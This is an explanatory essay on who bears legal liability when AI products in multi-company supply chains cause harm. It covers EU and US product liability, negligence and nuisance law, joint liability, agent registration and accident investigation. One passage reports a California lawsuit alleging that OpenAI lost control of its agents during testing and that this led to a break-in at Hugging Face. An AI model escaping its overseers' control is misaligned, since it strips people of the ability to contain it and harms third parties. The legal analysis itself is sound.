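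The supply chain behind an AI product also makes accountability harder to assign. In 2023, Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh described how companies linked by flows of data can together produce a result that none of them fully controls. Each company has an "accountability horizon", beyond which it cannot see who else is involved. The hospital, for example, knows its integrator but may not know whose model the integrator rents or where that model runs. Outsiders often can't see much further, because researchers have documented relatively few of these relationships, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026).

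*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a warning may never reach the user. A supplier may keep a known risk confidential, not realise it has created one, or supply something that becomes risky only in combination with other technology. The paper proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. This is a fair way for companies to divide the compensation bill among themselves, but if the patient had to work out those shares before collecting any money, the case could take years.

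### Moral crumple zones

Blame can also fall too heavily on one person, as in the "moral crumple zone" that Gaube, Langer and colleagues warn about. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish took the term from cars, whose crumple zones absorb the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the person who takes the blame ends up protecting the system and its makers.

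In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while driving itself. The software had no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and the safety driver had been looking at a phone. US accident investigators named the driver's inattention as the immediate cause but also criticised Uber's safety management and poor supervision of drivers. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was at fault, but attention was likely to lapse in a job that meant watching an automated car for hours.

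The doctor on the ward is in a similar position, because approving the order puts the doctor's name on it. Passi and Singh trace this arrangement partly to how companies describe their products. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control". Passi and Singh argue that builders and deployers should share responsibility for oversight, since they decide what users can see and how much time users have.

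### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will make it harder for a manufacturer to avoid liability by blaming the doctor. It replaces a product liability law from 1985 and covers products put on the market from December 9, 2026. Patients have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but they do not have to prove that anyone was careless.

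The directive explicitly counts software as a product. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use the product, whether it can keep learning, and the foreseeable effect of other products used with it. This comes close to the systems view. If the integrator should have expected hospitals to pair its retrieval step with a pharmacy database that had only one fixed limit, it could not defend that step just by showing that it worked in isolation.

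The integrator would be the most likely defendant in the overdose case because it manufactured the assistant. It is liable for defects in its own code and in the components it builds in. A component's maker is also liable if a defect in that component made the product defective. The developer would probably not be liable here, because its model calculated correctly and component makers have a defence when the fault lies in the design of the larger product. If the model had made an arithmetic error, the patient could claim against both companies.

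The doctor's approval would not reduce what the integrator owes the patient, because a manufacturer's liability does not shrink when someone else's act or omission contributed to the harm. The integrator also cannot use a contract to limit the patient's claim.

The patient still needs evidence, and the companies hold most of it. Once the patient shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order a company to disclose relevant records, with protection for trade secrets. The log that traces an order through every piece of software would be especially useful. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned.

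When a case is so technical that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The presumption about safety rules will help patients less until the AI Act's delayed high-risk rules apply to medical devices, although medical device law already does.

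Under the directive, a manufacturer that controls its product's software also remains liable for defects that an update introduces and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. Even if the assistant is exempt from the AI Act's high-risk rules, the integrator would risk liability by leaving a known fault in it.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves clients to bear losses caused by its AI agent, and the directive would not help them recover the money. The directive also does not make a hospital liable just for using a defective product. A patient who blames the rota would have to sue the hospital under national law.

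National governments have until December 9 to write the directive into their own law. By August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken preliminary steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands expected to adopt theirs in the autumn. A directive generally doesn't bind private companies until a country adopts it, so patients in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on older rules until then.

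The rules will also differ slightly between countries. The directive gives manufacturers a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Countries can remove this defence, and Finland will continue to exclude it. A developer might use the defence for some unexpected behaviour of a model, but it would hardly excuse an integrator that ignored the date on a weight.

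### When someone changes the product

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company or hospital takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another AI system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a hospital would become the provider of a general writing assistant if it set up the assistant to rank emergency patients by urgency, a use on the Act's high-risk list.

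The original provider must share necessary information and give reasonable technical help, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. Companies that supply parts for high-risk systems must also agree in writing what information and access they will provide, though some open-source parts are exempt.

Giving new duties to whoever changes the purpose is reasonable, since the original provider may know nothing about the change. But the new provider may know very little about the model, and the original provider can avoid the duty to help by excluding high-risk uses in advance. A hospital should therefore secure that help by contract before it changes anything. Article 25 is also part of the delayed high-risk rules.

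The Product Liability Directive has a similar rule about compensation. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, counts as a manufacturer. They are not liable if they prove that the defect was in a part the modification did not affect.

### Negligence and nuisance in the United States

A US patient who sues for negligence generally has to prove that a defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the injury. In 1947, Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a comparison. A defendant is careless if

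B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a date check would cost the integrator $20,000, and without it there is a 1 in 200 chance of a $10 million injury. P × L is $50,000, which is more than B, so leaving out the check is careless. Courts rarely have such exact figures, but the formula shows why it matters who knew about a risk and how cheaply they could have reduced it.

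Americans can also bring product liability claims without proving carelessness, though courts are still working out how such claims apply to AI. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court coordinated 12 cases against the company over psychological harm in February 2026. Florida's suit against OpenAI combines product liability with negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). In Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*, the law professor Robin Feldman says the central question is whether AI models are more like libraries or active advisers. She expects courts to weigh an alleged defect against how fixing it would affect the product.

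The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed over the Hugging Face break-in, uses the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws instead of a negligence claim. Its main allegation still resembles negligence. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and has refused to give investigators full details.

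California wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the alleged practices, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The court has not ruled on these claims.

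Public nuisance law is well suited to a continuing danger because the state can ask a court to stop the danger before anyone is injured. But courts disagree about how far the law extends. In 2017, a California appeals court largely upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint, while in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court rejected a nuisance claim against an opioid manufacturer.

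The EU directive would not cover a break-in during testing if the company had not yet put the product on the market or into service. It also compensates people, not companies such as Hugging Face. The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament now want a new law, which one Green member says should cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replies that the AI Act is enough and that parts of it are not yet in force. The AI Act can lead to fines and corrections, but it does not compensate victims.

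### Companies as group agents

California is suing OpenAI as a single organisation, although its staff each knew different things about what the agents were doing. The philosopher Christian List's theory of group agents helps explain why this can be fair. In Franklin and Rachman's *Q&A* (2026), he describes a "group agent" as a collective that represents its surroundings, has goals and can act on them. A company can meet these conditions, unlike a crowd moving through a street.

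List uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a group causes harm that nobody can trace to particular people. Corporate liability can fill the gap, because a company can pay compensation even if no employee is individually liable. In 1987, a US appeals court upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals. The trial judge had let the jury add together what different employees knew. Later courts have been wary of this approach, but it would suit a company whose teams each held part of a warning.

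The idea of group agency clarifies who is responsible on the ward if it is applied to the hospital, the integrator and the developer separately. Each organisation has goals and can change how it works. The chain has no common management and no assets of its own, so blaming "the system" would let these organisations avoid responsibility.

A swarm of AI agents is a harder case, since it might meet List's three conditions. List asks whether harm from such a system is like an avalanche, for which nobody is to blame, and how anyone could punish an AI that owns nothing. Until someone works out how to punish the swarm, holding it responsible would mostly help the company that runs it. The company chose to run the swarm and can stop it, even if the swarm is an agent in List's sense.

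### Duties, contracts and audit rights

A chain of companies can assign many duties before anything goes wrong. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already asks developers to do this inside their own organisations. The hospital and its suppliers need a similar shared list of who checks the date of a patient's recorded weight, who reviews the fixed dose limit, and who tells the others about a change. The people named need the time and authority to carry out their duties, or the list will create more moral crumple zones.

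Contracts can make such a list enforceable. Passi and Singh recommend that deployers secure audit rights, including access to incident records, and arrange independent review. Reed Smith advises companies to settle who supplies safety updates and to secure the information they would need to defend against a claim. But a small hospital may have little power to negotiate these terms with a large developer, and a powerful supplier can use the contract to push losses onto its customers, as JPMorgan does. Several hospitals could negotiate together, or a regulator could require minimum terms.

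### Joint liability and small integrators

When several companies are liable for the same injury, the new directive makes them jointly and severally liable, so the patient can recover the full amount from any of them. The company that pays can then try to recover the others' shares.

Suppose the model also made an error, and a court awards the patient €900,000, finding the integrator 70% responsible and the developer 30%. The integrator can pay only €200,000. If each company owed only its own share, the patient would receive €200,000 from the integrator and €270,000 from the developer, and lose the remaining €430,000. With joint liability, the developer makes up the difference, so the patient gets the full €900,000. The rule varies by US state. In California, negligent defendants are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each pays only its own share for pain and suffering.

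Joint liability can hurt small companies too. A patient might claim full compensation from a local integrator, which would then have to pursue a much larger developer abroad. Developers might also refuse to supply small integrators, or demand that they cover any losses. Under the directive, a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can agree not to recover compensation from that company. This would protect a small firm that sold a retrieval tool to a large integrator, but not a small integrator that builds a product around a large developer's model.

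Joint liability still seems the better rule for patients, who usually have no say in which companies a hospital uses and cannot check whether those companies could pay compensation. Exempting small integrators would shift the risk to patients. A better way to help small integrators would be compulsory insurance for products that can cause serious injury. If an integrator has a 1 in 200 chance each year of a €900,000 claim, the premium would be €4,500 a year plus the insurer's costs and profit. Most small companies could afford that more easily than a single €900,000 bill.

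AI makes these risks hard to insure because insurers have few past claims to learn from and many products share a model. One bad update could cause the same injury in 100 hospitals and leave the insurer facing €90 million in claims at once. Insurers would have to limit how much they cover for any one model or pass some of the risk to other insurers. They could also charge less if an integrator shows the date beside every weight, which would reward prevention before anyone sues.

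### Registering AI agents

Victims can't get compensation if they can't find anyone to sue. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes that governments require AI agents to carry a public, traceable identity linked to a person or company, much as businesses already have to register an address where a court can send legal papers. Anyone dealing commercially with an agent would have to check its registration, and the authorities could revoke that registration if the agent broke the rules. Revocation would act as a kind of off-switch, because businesses could no longer legally deal with the agent.

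Registration would help most when agents deal with strangers on the internet. On the ward, everyone already knows who sold the assistant, and a registration number would not show whether the integrator or the hospital was at fault. Revoking an agent's registration could also interrupt treatment unless the hospital had a manual fallback.

Hadfield thinks the law might eventually let AI agents own property and be sued in their own names, as companies can. These agents would then have to hold assets or insurance to pay claims. Otherwise, a company could put its riskiest work in the name of an agent with an empty bank account.

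### Independent accident investigation

In aviation, investigating why an accident happened is separate from deciding who pays for it. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent another accident. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot enforce them. The companies involved can supply technical experts, but their lawyers and insurers cannot represent them in the investigation. Courts hearing damages claims cannot use the board's conclusions about the cause, but they can use many of its factual findings.

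This arrangement gives engineers less reason to hide mistakes. The federal body that Arnold and Llerena want for AI incidents would need to test the same model version as well as demand documents. It could examine the one-year rule, the fixed dose limit and the rota together and make recommendations to each organisation involved. England set a precedent in healthcare in 2023 by creating an independent body to investigate patient safety without assigning blame.

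Patients might worry that confidential interviews would hide evidence they need in court. The American compromise is a good starting point because it protects the investigators' conclusions while keeping most of the facts available. The patient in the overdose case could then get the order log for a lawsuit, and the integrator's engineers could explain the one-year rule to investigators without building the patient's legal case.

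Investigators could not examine every wrong dose, so they would have to choose incidents that might happen again elsewhere. This overdose would qualify even if the patient had recovered fully, because every other hospital that bought the assistant may still be using the one-year rule.
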